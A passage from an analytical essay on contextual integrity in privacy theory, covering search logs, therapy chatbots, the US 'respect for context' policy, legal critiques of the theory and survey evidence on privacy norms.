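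Finally, the evaluator has to look for differences that weaken the norm's justification. The obvious one is money, since public libraries are funded mostly by taxes and search engines by advertising. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned in an early paper that the goals of advertising do not always match those of good search. Nissenbaum, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, replies that private payment doesn't put an activity entirely under the norms of the market. For example, a doctor who charges fees still has to meet the standards of medicine.

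The comparison with libraries is persuasive up to a point, but a search company can use its logs to improve its results, whereas a library can run a catalogue well without knowing who searched for what. The case for keeping searches confidential therefore carries over better than the case for deleting them at once. An analogy may justify only part of the norm an evaluator hopes to borrow.

These tests work when the new practice has a fairly clear purpose. Nissenbaum describes Facebook as a mixture of personal, intimate, political and professional life, and no older institution combined all of those.

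### Technologies that change the norms

Prégent argues that contextual integrity can assess a socially disruptive technology only in retrospect. Philosophers use this term for technologies that fundamentally upset social life, and her examples include civil aviation, the atomic bomb, the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web. An evaluator needs settled norms to compare a practice with and settled values to judge it by. A socially disruptive technology unsettles both, and new norms and values take years to form. Prégent has also ruled out borrowing norms from a similar context in the meantime.

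Search engines show why a retrospective verdict would be worth little. Someone who waited for people's habits to settle after the Web entered the public domain in 1993 would have found that companies had been logging queries for years and that most people kept searching anyway. If that had become the norm, the logging would conform to it. The same drift made doorbell cameras seem normal, and it lets the companies that introduce a technology set the standard for judging it.

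Prégent could accept all this, because she wants governments to assess such technologies by some other method rather than wait. She doesn't specify the method, beyond suggesting that it might draw on research into how technology and society change together.

Regulators would also find it hard to know when to use contextual integrity. Prégent admits that she offers no clear threshold for when a technology counts as socially disruptive. Regulators often can't tell in advance how disruptive a new product will be, so they may learn only afterwards that contextual integrity was the wrong tool.

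A disruptive technology also leaves some norms in place. The pill changed what people expected of sex, marriage and women's careers, but a doctor who told a woman's employer that she was taking it would have broken the same norm of confidentiality as before. Prégent says that the moral evaluation becomes "null" when the values of a context change, but the evaluation also uses general values such as fairness and autonomy. She argues that people always have to adapt these to the context. That makes general values harder to apply while the context is changing, but they are still useful.

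In 2019, Nissenbaum conceded much of the factual point. She had learned from presenting the theory to various audiences that countless new practices are hard to compare with anything earlier. One of her examples is mobile health, where companies now capture people's heart rates continuously and a step counter can record features of a person's gait that reveal an early muscle or joint problem. She accepted that it may even be impossible to find entrenched norms for such flows of information.

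Her solution was to let the evaluator go directly from describing the flow to evaluating it morally, without a precedent. This addresses one of Prégent's objections, since a practice no longer has to fail a comparison before anyone examines it. Prégent cites the concession but still treats the comparison as a necessary first step.

Nissenbaum had already sketched the method in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*. She imagined a politician's website that invites citizens to respond, where no existing rule covers the digital traces that visitors leave. People discuss politics more frankly when they are not monitored, and they become more guarded if they expect the campaign to pass on their views for money or favours. Reasoning backwards from the purpose of the discussion leads to a rule against passing on views in this way.

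### Data that means nothing yet

Even the amended procedure starts by describing the flow, including the type of information, but some data has no recognisable type when a device first records it. Nissenbaum calls such data "primitives" and compares them to a mark in wet sand. Someone who comes closer sees that the mark is a footprint, and a skilled tracker might recognise it as an escaped prisoner's. Similarly, an electrical pulse in a computer turns out to be a mouse click, and the click an order for shoes or a search for information about syphilis.

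People have expectations about who may learn that they looked up syphilis, but none about electrical pulses. This problem is more basic than the lack of a precedent for search logs. Everyone knew what a search query was, but an evaluator can't fill in one of the five parameters, the information type, for a primitive such as an electrical pulse.

Theories based on consent do no better here. Nissenbaum argues that a person can't meaningfully choose to release data if she doesn't understand what it is. Treating privacy as secrecy only postpones the question. Nobody thinks all data should be secret, and deciding which data deserves protection requires knowing what it means.

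One solution is to classify raw data by what the recipient can infer from it. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Severin Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe an experiment in which a phone recorded its acceleration while participants walked or made other movements. The participants then answered a questionnaire about their emotions. The researchers used the acceleration data to infer the type of movement, and the movement to infer the emotion. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "proxy hopping" and warn that errors can accumulate at each hop.

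Engelmann and Nissenbaum are sceptical of many such inferences. They object, for example, to a study that used a questionnaire to divide people into depressed and healthy, then looked for signs of depression in the colours of their social media photographs. They argue that doctors diagnose depression from several kinds of evidence, including interviews and medical history, and that colours have no clear conceptual connection to the illness.

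Given this scepticism, it seems reasonable to treat raw data according to what the recipient can reliably infer from it, and to revise that treatment as AI models improve. If every sensor reading counted as information about someone's emotions, the norms for emotions would restrict almost everything a phone records. If inferences didn't count at all, a company could collect the readings as "motion data" and infer the emotions later. But an unreliable inference can also do harm, for example if an employer wrongly concludes that an applicant is depressed, so how the recipient uses the data matters as well as how accurate the inference is.

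Nissenbaum denies that privacy norms automatically carry over from raw data to what someone infers from it, or the reverse. She draws an analogy with ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that farmers in the United States could once buy freely. After terrorists used it in bombs, the government proposed in 2011 to register people who bought more than a certain amount. On her account, regulators could likewise restrict an innocuous kind of data because of what others can infer from it.

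She was also becoming persuaded that the theory needs a sixth parameter, for how the information is used. With colleagues, she was developing a concept of "origin" for cases where the type of information no longer gives enough protection. Either addition would help with the phone, because even before anyone knows what a reading reveals, someone can say that it came from a motion sensor or that an employer may not use it in hiring.

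### The cost of having no baseline

Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that norms do not govern every possible flow of information. Where no norm exists, whether a flow is appropriate can be indeterminate, in the sense that the question may have no answer, not that careful people may disagree about it. They add that such a flow can still be legitimate or illegitimate.

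This creates a small puzzle for a theory that defines privacy as appropriate flow. If a company sells a new kind of sensor data, someone might be able to show that the sale is illegitimate but not that it violates privacy. Nissenbaum could avoid this result by calling a flow appropriate when it fits the norm that a moral evaluation would support, whether or not people already follow that norm. But "appropriate" would then no longer refer to anything an observer could find in existing practice.

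The practical problem is larger. Without a baseline, the verdict depends entirely on the moral evaluation, and two people who weigh interests and ends differently have no presumption to settle a close case. Suppose they find the benefits of logging searches, such as better results, about equal to the damage to free inquiry. If the library's norm had a presumption in its favour, the logging would count as a violation, because the company would have failed to justify it. Without that presumption, they would reach no verdict, and the company would go on logging because nobody had given it a reason to stop.

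Nissenbaum could restore a default by requiring whoever introduces a new flow of information to justify it, even where there is no norm to break. This rule would suit search logs, and it has some support, since people can rarely take back information once others have it. But new flows lack a settled accommodation, so the broader rule would need its own defence. It would also slow down harmless inventions.

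Old norms are still useful as evidence when evaluating a new technology. Public libraries have shown that an institution can serve people's curiosity while keeping their reading confidential, so a search company that says it can't do the same should have to explain the difference. This precedent gives the evaluator firmer grounds than her own opinion of free inquiry.

### When old norms still apply

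Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that people who treat AI as new ethical ground tend to discard norms that still apply to it. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn, who objected in 1991 to treating any wrong that involves a computer as a matter of computer ethics. By that logic, Gotterbarn said, robbing someone with a scalpel would be a matter of medical ethics.

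Mussgnug's clearest example for privacy is the mental health chatbot. Companies present these chatbots as comparable to traditional therapy, and people tell them about their most painful experiences. In a 2022 report, the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, described such apps' handling of data as a "data harvesting bonanza". Some apps shared users' data for targeted advertising. An evaluator who treats chatbots as a new kind of thing has to work out from scratch who may receive this information. But if they are a new part of mental health care, the norm of therapeutic confidentiality already covers them, and the sharing is a prima facie violation.

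Mussgnug extends the argument to norms unrelated to privacy. Researchers who measure poverty have learned to validate measures and explain their limitations. He argues that machine-learning developers who estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data often do neither, and that aid could go to the wrong places as a result. In his view, describing AI as uncharted territory encourages this neglect because it directs attention to writing new principles. It also lets developers treat the old norms as optional until someone has translated them for AI. He observes that this is convenient for ethicists too, who can advise on both medicine and finance without knowing much about either.

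Mussgnug and Prégent agree that a context's own norms should govern what happens in it, but they disagree about how often technology creates new contexts. Mussgnug's argument reveals a danger in Prégent's position: a company can exploit a claim of novelty just as it can exploit a bad comparison. If socially disruptive technologies were exempt from contextual integrity, the maker of a therapy chatbot would have good reason to call its product disruptive.

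Mussgnug calls his conservatism "measured and conditional". He accepts that established norms may be sexist or colonial and that people sometimes introduce a technology to overturn them, but he wants those people to justify the change by reference to the norms they are replacing. He also restricts his argument to the kinds of AI that most ethicists and regulators now deal with, and allows that an autonomous artificial general intelligence might require a fundamental rethinking.

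His approach requires judgement about which parts of a norm still make sense, which means asking what the practice was for, as with the library card. Therapists commonly discuss patients with a supervisor, who helps them give better treatment. A chatbot company might claim the same exception to confidentiality for engineers who read conversations to improve the software. The comparison is poor if the engineers have no clinical training and the improvements mainly keep people using the app for longer.

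How a company describes its product can help decide whether an old norm applies. Nissenbaum argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that when a company calls its website a university, a bank or a medical centre, it invites people to judge the site by the norms of that institution. A chatbot sold as a therapist should therefore keep what users tell it confidential, as a therapist would, however new the software is.

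General-purpose chatbots are a harder case, because their makers promise no particular service and people use them for almost anything. Mussgnug replies that people also move between work, church and their friends' homes, and must respect the norms of each. He thinks a general-purpose model should do the same, and suggests that developers could make it adapt to each context, train separate versions or prohibit some uses. He admits that this is "a tall order". A user may start by asking about a tax return and move on to the divorce that complicated it, probably without mentioning that the context has changed.

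## When regulators and judges apply the theory

The company behind a therapy chatbot has a stake in how people describe its product, as do most parties who appear before a regulator or a judge. Companies can make a lot of money from an ambiguity that philosophers find merely puzzling. Between 2012 and 2015, the United States government tried to make context part of its privacy policy, and companies had a lot to say about what the word meant.

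### "Respect for context"

In February 2012, the Obama White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles. Six closely resembled the fair information practice principles, but the third, "respect for context", was new. It gave consumers a right to expect that companies would use their data in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data".

Campaign groups and technology companies that seldom agreed about privacy both welcomed the document. The Electronic Privacy Information Center praised it, and Google said it was "on board". In her 2015 article, Nissenbaum suspected that they did not really agree, because they might mean different things by "context".

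She went through comments that companies and trade associations had submitted, mostly in 2010 and 2011, while the government was preparing the policy. Some treated a context as a technology platform. Intuit, which makes accounting software, argued that information for routing a request over the internet needed different standards from a record of a visit to the doctor. Others treated it as a company's business model. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, wanted industry to set the limits on how companies use data, based on "the unique needs of a company's business model". AT&T asked to describe its purposes in categories as broad as "for marketing purposes".

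TRUSTe and Intuit also used "context" in a third sense, to mean an industry or sector. TRUSTe pointed out that the United States already had separate laws for credit reports, banks and medical records. The remaining sense was a social sphere, the meaning used in contextual integrity.

To show why the choice of meaning matters, Nissenbaum applies all four to a federal law on telephone companies. The law lets a company listen to calls only as far as necessary to provide the service or protect its property, and monitor them at random only for quality checks.

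| Meaning of "context" | What respecting it requires | When a telephone company may listen |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Staying within what the technology makes possible | Whenever its equipment allows |
| Business model | Following the company's own commercial aims | When it can profit, for example by scanning calls for customers' interests |
| Industry | Following standards that companies in the trade develop | When those standards permit |
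| Social sphere | Following norms that serve the ends of the sphere | To keep the service working and protect its property |

She claims only that the first three would have supported an argument for these practices, not that they would have led to them. If a platform defines the context, anything the platform can do is allowed. For example, once internet users could delete the cookies that advertisers used to track them, companies found other ways to track them across sites. Someone who equated context with technology would have had no grounds to object.

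If "context" means a company's business model, the company can do almost whatever it likes. Industry standards are better because they at least bind a company to something outside its own plans, but the largest companies may write them. Nissenbaum thinks this danger is worst in the information industry. The standards could improve if "industry" also covered politics, religion and family life, but the word would then mean much the same as "social sphere". She therefore proposed adding "social" to the principle, so that companies would have to respect the social context.

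A company could reply that she, too, had picked the meaning that suited her. She accepts all four meanings as valid uses of the word and defends hers by what it would achieve. That is a fair way to choose between readings of a policy meant to improve on existing practice, because a right that a company can satisfy by following its own business plan doesn't improve much.

### What became of the principle

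The government first used the new policy to bring companies and campaigners together to write a code of conduct for mobile apps. Nissenbaum accepted the code as a minimum but objected to treating apps as a single context. A fitness tracker and a taxi service can both be phone apps, but she thought their providers had different duties to users.

In February 2015, before her article came out, the White House released a draft law, the *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015). It defined context as the circumstances surrounding a company's processing of personal data and listed eleven factors, including how often people dealt with the company directly, what reasonable users understood about its practices, and which data it would foreseeably use to market a product they had requested. No factor referred to a social sphere or its ends. The list was open-ended, so a regulator could have considered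 the norms of therapy when judging a therapy chatbot, but the draft did not require this.

Users' understanding also counted if it came from the company's own notices, so a company could help define the context by announcing what it intended to do. The older approach, which the 2012 principle was supposed to improve on, had the same weakness.

The consequences of acting out of context were mild as well. Contextual integrity includes a presumption against flows that break entrenched norms, but under the draft a company whose processing was not "reasonable in light of context" could usually go ahead once it had analysed the risks and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, including giving people notice and some choice. The draft also excluded data generally available to the public, although the combination of such data in databases like Lotus's was the problem that had led Nissenbaum to the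 theory.

The draft angered privacy advocates (Flaherty, 2015, *White House introduces bill to protect consumer data privacy*), who said it was filled with loopholes (Consumer Watchdog, 2015, *Advocates Say White House Privacy Proposal Filled With Loopholes*). The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2015) noted that individuals could not sue under it, and that companies following an approved code of conduct would have a safe harbour from prosecution. Within three weeks, commentators were calling the proposal dead on arrival, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *Privacy Monday* (2015). Congress never passed it. State legislatures have since adopted many privacy laws, but Diamantis finds that these still rest mainly on notice and choice.

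Companies chose meanings of "context" that suited them, and several used more than one. This is limited evidence against contextual integrity, because most of the comments came before the principle, so the companies were trying to influence a policy, not misapplying one. They also exploited an undefined word rather than Nissenbaum's theory, which excludes three of the four meanings. If Congress had added her word, companies could no longer have argued that a context was a business model. They would have had to argue about which social sphere they were in, a dispute Diamantis expects them to win.

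### A prediction about judges

Diamantis predicts what would happen to privacy if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule. He works in the tradition of legal realism, whose followers study how judges are likely to decide cases rather than how they should. He imagines a neutral judge who sincerely tries to apply the theory to disputes between data-collecting companies and individuals. He believes real judges tend to favour business, so assuming neutrality makes his task harder.

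He accepts that the theory might help consumers at first, because a well-meaning judge could use it to stop some of the worst practices. But he worries about what would happen over many cases and years.

A judge applying the theory would have to weigh values ranging from autonomy and democracy to efficiency and the pursuit of wealth, and the theory doesn't rank them. Diamantis recalls that in 1935 the Supreme Court objected to a law that told the president to balance just three considerations, because it left his discretion "virtually unfettered". The comparison is loose, since that case concerned how much lawmaking power Congress could give the president. Judges do balance many factors when they decide where a child should live after a divorce, but those decisions are also hard to predict, which is what worries Diamantis.

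The parties would also dispute the context. Nissenbaum sees someone using a search engine as a researcher. Google might call the same person a customer, or part of the audience it sells to advertisers. The advertisers and the owners of the websites in the results would have their own descriptions. Diamantis thinks all four descriptions could be accurate but impossible to reconcile. Nissenbaum rejects letting business interests be "the sole arbiters of context", but a neutral judge could hardly make consumers the sole arbiters instead. Even a description that favours consumers may produce the wrong result, as Diamantis's example of a search engine demanding identification was meant to show.

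The policy record makes this part of the prediction believable, since companies offered self-serving descriptions even before they were in litigation. But a judge doesn't have to accept those descriptions, just as she doesn't have to accept a contract's classification of a worker.

### Why complexity would favour companies

Uncertainty helps the side that is better able to exploit it. A company can pay lawyers to find favourable analogies and experts to explain data flows that few others understand. It can also take the same position in every court, while the individuals who sue it have different aims and often do so only once.

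Companies have a further advantage because they build the places where the disputed exchanges happen. A judge deciding what people expected from a new app will look for documents, and the privacy policy may be the only one that both sides have seen, even if the user clicked "I agree" without reading it. Diamantis predicts that such policies would regain much of the influence that contextual integrity was meant to take from them. The 2015 bill similarly counted a company's notices as part of the context.

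Wealthy litigants do well under simple rules too. If a law forbids sharing data without consent, a company can hire someone to write a consent form that few people will refuse. A vaguer standard may even restrain a cautious company more, because its lawyers can't tell exactly what the standard allows. Diamantis needs to show that contextual integrity would increase the advantage of wealth, and his main argument is that it gives the parties many things to dispute.

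Contextual integrity is also not the only approach that leaves room for abuse. Tschantz and Nissenbaum examined a method for assessing privacy risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They identified several points at which an analyst could "weaponize" her discretion to play down risks or serve her organisation's interests. The 2015 draft would have relied on companies to do this general kind of analysis themselves. Evidence that other approaches can be abused does not refute Diamantis, who accepts that every rival theory may be worse, but it makes his warning less useful for choosing between theories.

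### Norm drift in court

Lisa Austin's worry that people get used to surveillance becomes more serious when a court applies the norms. Suppose a search company at first uses its logs only to improve its results. The next year it uses them to choose advertisements, then shares them with a sister company, and finally sells them to anyone who pays. If each step is small, nobody may notice enough of a change to sue. By the time someone does, the judge may compare the sale with the previous year's sharing instead of the original practice.

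Diamantis argues that companies could do this deliberately and gain legal approval at every step. He observes that Nissenbaum recognised the problem of gradual change in her 2010 book but could only hope that established contexts would be robust enough to resist it.

The theory offers slightly more here than he allows. Sharing logs with a sister company changes the recipient, so it is a prima facie violation however small the change seems, and a judge who received the case should go on to the moral evaluation. But individuals rarely sue over small changes, and Diamantis notes that most privacy statutes don't let them. A regulator who reviewed companies' practices every year and kept a record of the original ones could catch changes that no single customer would notice.

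### Errors that last

Diamantis argues that even a fair judge's errors against privacy tend to become permanent, while errors in its favour do not. If she wrongly forbids a legitimate practice, the company can change it a little and try again. But if she wrongly permits a harmful one, people adjust to it, and their new expectations become the baseline for the next case.

Suppose a firm wants to adopt a practice that judges should refuse. Every year it tries a slightly different form of the practice, someone sues, and there is a 10% chance that the judge wrongly allows it. Once allowed, the practice permanently becomes the norm. The chance that judges refuse it 20 years in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that they wrongly allow it within 20 years is about 88%. That chance passes 50% in the seventh year.

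Wrongful refusals, by contrast, rarely last. If judges wrongly refuse a legitimate practice 10% of the time, the chance that they refuse it two years in a row is 1%.

The figure of 88% depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the invented model | Chance of a wrongful loosening in 20 years |
|---|---|
| No change | 88% |
| The firm tries only every five years | 34% |
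| An appeal court corrects four in five wrongful permissions | 33% |
| Judges err 1% of the time | 18% |
| The first refusal binds all later judges | 10% |
| A practice becomes the norm only after judges allow it three years running | Less than 2% |

In the model, each year's decision is independent, and somebody sues every year. The first assumption may be too pessimistic, because judges can read earlier decisions and see that the new version is much like the old one. The second may be too optimistic, because if nobody sued, the firm could introduce the practice without persuading a judge.

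Appeals would help most if individuals could afford them. A statute could do more, because legislators can forbid a practice outright or reverse a bad decision without waiting for customs to change. The telephone law does not depend on what callers have come to expect, so a company can't make eavesdropping legal by doing it a little more each year. Regulators could make repeated attempts expensive by fining the firm each time one failed. These measures are not part of contextual integrity, but a court that adopted the theory would still work alongside legislators and regulators.

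A real court has also reversed a permissive decision. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to tap telephones without a warrant, but it overturned that decision in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Nissenbaum attributes the reversal largely to the place telephones had taken in social life by then. People's growing dependence on a technology strengthened the case for protecting them, whereas Diamantis expects familiarity to weaken it. But the reversal took almost forty years, and it restrained the police rather than a company whose profits depended on listening.

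### How much precedent would help

Courts usually clarify vague standards by deciding cases. "Reasonable care" means little in the abstract, but after many lawsuits a driver or a surgeon has a fair idea of what it requires. Diamantis doubts that contextual integrity would become clearer this way. Norms vary from one context to another, so a decision about search engines would offer little guidance on fitness trackers, and Nissenbaum herself recommends settling conflicts between contexts case by case. Some researchers who use the theory also want to consider individuals' attitudes and experience. If courts did so, a decision might not even apply to another person in the same context.

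This is hard to reconcile with the argument about lasting errors. If a decision has so little authority, a wrongful permission shouldn't bind the next judge either. Another customer could sue over the same practice and would probably win. Diamantis can answer that the error lasts because people's expectations change, even if the decision has no legal force. But expectations take time to change, and until they do, other customers have a chance to correct the mistake. The last row of the table illustrates how much that chance could matter.

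The two arguments fit together best if a company faces few lawsuits. Because precedent is weak, the company can then reopen questions it has lost, and few plaintiffs will challenge its wins. The prediction therefore depends as much on whether people can afford to sue, and are legally allowed to, as on the theory the judge applies.

### Three repairs

Diamantis suggests three changes that might reduce the danger, although he doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity.

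One is to describe every context from the point of view of a single party, probably the consumer. This would settle some disputes. Employees who wear a sleep tracker to look after their health could insist on the norms of health care, even if the personnel department disagreed. But people use the same service for different reasons. Some visit Facebook to see their friends, and others to sell a sofa or organise a protest. Diamantis also fears that this change would replace the social context with one party's perception of it. And the person whom the information concerns is not always the weaker party. A politician, for example, might describe his votes in the legislature as a private matter.

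His second repair is to limit or rank the values. For example, judges might put individual dignity first unless the stakes for efficiency or security were very high. They would still have to decide what dignity requires and when the stakes are high enough. Diamantis worries that this would reduce the integrity of a context to a single moral consideration. It need not, because a ranking could give priority to contextual ends, which differ from one context to another. That would keep the feature that Nissenbaum regards as distinctive. Of the three repairs, this one requires the least change to the theory.

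The third is to prohibit some practices everywhere, even if people get used to them. Diamantis mentions facial recognition in public spaces, which the city of Portland restricted in 2020. A general ban would settle the case of the doorbell camera that identifies callers, because nobody would have to show that the street's norms had once been different. It would also stop a firm from trying the same practice every year. Diamantis thinks a ban would remove all uncertainty about how the law treats the banned practices, though lawyers would no doubt still argue about what counts as a public space.

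Universal bans fit poorly with a theory that ties every norm to a context. That matters to philosophers who want one account of privacy to explain every violation, but a legislature doesn't need one. It can ban a few practices in every context and let judges apply contextual norms to the rest. The bans would limit how far those norms could change over time.

### Replies and a test case

Diamantis complained that the theory's architects had barely responded to their critics. When he searched Google Scholar in September 2025, he found only six papers by Nissenbaum and her regular co-authors that cited the critical works he discusses, and one of the six acknowledged the criticism. He may have missed some papers, because Google Scholar has gaps. Nissenbaum did answer the general charge of conservatism in 2019.

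The theory's researchers met again in June 2026. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) records no direct reply to Diamantis, but it summarises a talk by the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe on a closely related danger, which he called "context gaming". In context gaming, an organisation shapes what users expect, for example through a misleading design, so that a questionable flow appears to follow the norms. Apthorpe proposed adding a second test, data minimisation, the European legal principle that organisations should use only the personal data they need for a specified purpose.

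The data minimisation and user expectation tests have different weaknesses. A company can get around data minimisation by defining its purpose broadly, but it may then go beyond what users expect. If it changes their expectations instead, it still has to show that it needs the data. Getting around both tests is harder than getting around one, although a company that designs the app and states its purpose has some control over both.

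The closest the theory has come to a test in court is a Chinese case against the technology company Tencent. The Beijing Internet Court gave a first-instance judgment on 30 July 2020, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law (2020). A user named Huang had discovered that Tencent's reading app automatically linked to her contacts on WeChat, the company's messaging service, and that those contacts could see her virtual bookshelf.

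The law firm Guantao's commentary on this case and a similar one against the video app Douyin, *结合场景,动态考量*, identifies "context" and "reasonable expectation" as the key terms in both judgments. In Huang's case, the judges looked at how the app used information instead of sorting it into fixed categories. Guantao thinks Nissenbaum's theory may have influenced this approach. Alex Chanhou Lou told the 2026 symposium that the theory increasingly works as a "doctrinal instrument" in Chinese legal discourse, which makes Guantao's suggestion plausible but doesn't show that the judges applied Nissenbaum's procedure.

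According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court found that Tencent had infringed Huang's rights over her personal information when it linked her contacts by default, and awarded her 6,600 yuan, about $950. The court rejected her claim that Tencent had violated her privacy. The judges reasoned that books could also meet users' expectation of "knowledge sharing and cultural exchange".

Nissenbaum's comparison of search engines with libraries started from the idea that what people read is confidential. The Beijing judges emphasised a more sociable purpose of reading, which helped Tencent defeat Huang's privacy claim. Diamantis expects this kind of dispute over descriptions. Huang still received compensation because Chinese law also gave her rights over personal information that did not depend on whether her bookshelf was private. The award was too small to discourage a company of Tencent's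 size from trying something similar.

The case counts slightly against his claim about precedent, since it seems that judges who decide by context can still hope to guide other judges. Xu (2020), in *China's Internet platforms may face more lawsuits over data processing*, thought that the two rulings might serve as a template for later disputes. The Beijing Internet Court has since included a mobile reading app case, apparently this one, in a list of ten typical cases on data and algorithms.

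American judges already face a similar question when they decide whether the police have carried out a search. *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025) traces the usual test to Justice Harlan's opinion in *Katz*. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Courts have traditionally treated the second part as a normative question. But whether readers expect their friends to see their bookshelves is partly a question of fact, and a court could find out by asking them.

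## What surveys of privacy norms show

A court could survey a few hundred readers to find out whether they expect their friends to see their bookshelves. But a question such as "Is your reading private?" leaves out most of what matters in contextual integrity. One reader may picture her sister looking at the shelf and another his boss, so they may give opposite answers even if they agree on whether each should see it. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) argue in *Measuring Privacy* that survey questions are highly ambiguous unless they specify such details.

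The usual remedy is the factorial vignette survey, which the technology ethicist Kirsten Martin adapted to contextual integrity. Respondents rate many short descriptions of information flows, and the researchers vary the parameters across descriptions. The examples below combine entries from the lists in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018), a survey about internet-connected devices.

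| Version | Description to rate |
|---|---|
| Original | A sleep monitor sends its owner's sleeping habits to the owner's doctor, with the owner's consent |
| Different recipient | A sleep monitor sends its owner's sleeping habits to the manufacturer, with the owner's consent |
| Different transmission principle | A sleep monitor sends its owner's sleeping habits to the owner's doctor, for indefinite storage |

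If people rate the original higher than the version with the manufacturer, the recipient explains the difference, because everything else is the same.

Surveys with more factors combine them at random instead of using matched pairs. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied the sharing of ChatGPT conversations. They used seven recipients, three locations and eight purposes, which makes 168 combinations before counting their other four factors. Each of 300 American users rated 30 randomly assembled vignettes. Hospitals were about as likely as technology companies to appear alongside consent or advertising, so the difference between their average ratings estimates the effect of the recipient alone.

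### What changes people's answers

People's privacy expectations depend on the parameters, much as the theory predicts. Martin and Nissenbaum asked 569 people how well various uses of information met their privacy expectations. The ratings for sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and what they did with it, and much less on respondents' general attitudes. The legal scholar Alan Westin, whose surveys influenced American privacy policy, had divided the public into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. Martin and Nissenbaum found that even the unconcerned rated the uses, on average, as failing to meet their expectations. In *Privacy of Public Data*, they also argued against sorting information into private and public, since the type of information is only one of several things that shape what people expect.

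Apthorpe and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults to rate 3,840 information flows on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). Flows to the owner's immediate family averaged between 0.49 and 1.38, depending on the condition attached, while flows for advertising averaged between −1.51 and −1.24, depending on the recipient. Ratings also depended on whether the information suited the device. Respondents objected less to a refrigerator sending its owner's eating habits (an average of −0.35) than to any other device sending them.

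Consent did more than any other condition to make a flow acceptable, and it was the only one with a positive average for every recipient. This may support the view that privacy is control over one's own information. But control can't fully explain the ratings, because even with consent the average was 1.38 for the owner's family and 0.58 for government intelligence agencies.

The chatbot survey fits the theory less well. Tran and colleagues found that consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details changed people's ratings, but they detected no effect of recipient, purpose, location or type of content. For example, there was no detectable difference between users' ratings of sharing with an insurance company and sharing with a hospital. By contrast, *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, by Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton, had found that the researcher's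 field, the content, the purpose and people's awareness of the data collection all affected how comfortable they felt about research on Facebook posts.

Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to sharing chatbot conversations no matter who receives them. In every vignette, the conversations went from ChatGPT to somebody else, so if the norm is that they should stay with ChatGPT, sharing them with any recipient would break it. The result would then fit contextual integrity, but it fits equally well with the view that consent is what matters. Adding the user's own doctor as a recipient might help distinguish the two explanations.

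The two surveys' results also differ on anonymity, which made a statistically significant difference in fewer than 10% of Apthorpe and colleagues' comparisons. But Apthorpe and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about 37 people answered each question, and because the researchers ran hundreds of tests, they counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 trials.

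### How much people agree

An evaluator looking for an entrenched norm needs to know whether most people share an expectation, and an average rating may not show this. Suppose 36 people rate a flow on the scale from −2 to 2. The average is 0 whether they all choose "neutral" or split evenly between "completely acceptable" and "completely unacceptable".

In surveys of mobile phone users in 2013 and 2014, Martin gathered 77,480 ratings from 1,915 people, or about 40 each. Even that many ratings can give a very precise average without showing how many people hold the average view.

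Averages near the ends of the scale leave less room for disagreement. The mildest average for advertising was −1.24. The share of favourable answers, *p*, would be largest if everyone who approved chose "somewhat acceptable", which scores 1, and everyone else chose −2. In that case *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −1.24, so *p* is about 25%. At least about three-quarters of respondents therefore did not find the advertising flows acceptable, whoever received the information, which is good evidence of a shared norm.

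The same reasoning gives a weaker result for intelligence agencies that have the owner's consent. The average of 0.58 is positive, but up to 47% of respondents could have called the flow unacceptable. These averages also pool different devices and kinds of information, so opinion on any single flow could be more divided.

Martin and Nissenbaum's conclusion that people have a "common vision" of privacy violations should also be read with care. They compared Westin's groups with one another, and groups can have similar averages even when the members of each disagree. Such disagreement would matter because Martin and Nissenbaum also conclude that regulators need not rely so heavily on individual choice to accommodate differences between consumers.

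Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) counted answers instead of averaging them. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, they surveyed 451 students and recent graduates of American universities, aged 18 to 26. A typical question was whether a professor may share a student's grade with the student's teaching assistant in confidence. About 30 people answered each of 1,411 such questions, choosing "yes", "no" or an option for questions that did not make sense.

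More than half the respondents gave the same yes or no answer for 68% of the flows. Two-thirds did so for only 29%, or 415 flows, and the answer for 300 of those was no. Confusing questions explain some of the shortfall, because the total included "does not make sense" replies. Still, agreement was modest for people of similar age and education who were answering questions about a setting they all knew.

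On 36 flows, equal numbers of people said yes and no. The population may be evenly divided on more flows than that, because exact ties are uncommon in small samples. If 30 people from an evenly divided population answer yes or no, they will tie only about one time in seven, and the rest of the time one side will have a majority by chance.

Researchers at a 2019 symposium on the theory wondered how many people must share an expectation before it becomes a norm (Taft 2019, *The 2nd Symposium on Applications of Contextual Integrity*). Nissenbaum allows that a norm may be approximate or known only locally, but this doesn't set a threshold. In the education survey, raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds reduced the number of approved flows from 315 to 115.

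### Whose expectations count

Averages can also hide the people a practice endangers. Suppose a school asks pupils whether it should send their marks home automatically. Nine in ten call this somewhat acceptable, and one in ten, whose fathers beat them for bad marks, call it completely unacceptable. The average score is 0.7, higher than the score for intelligence agencies with consent. An evaluator who treated that average as the norm would presume that the school should send the marks.

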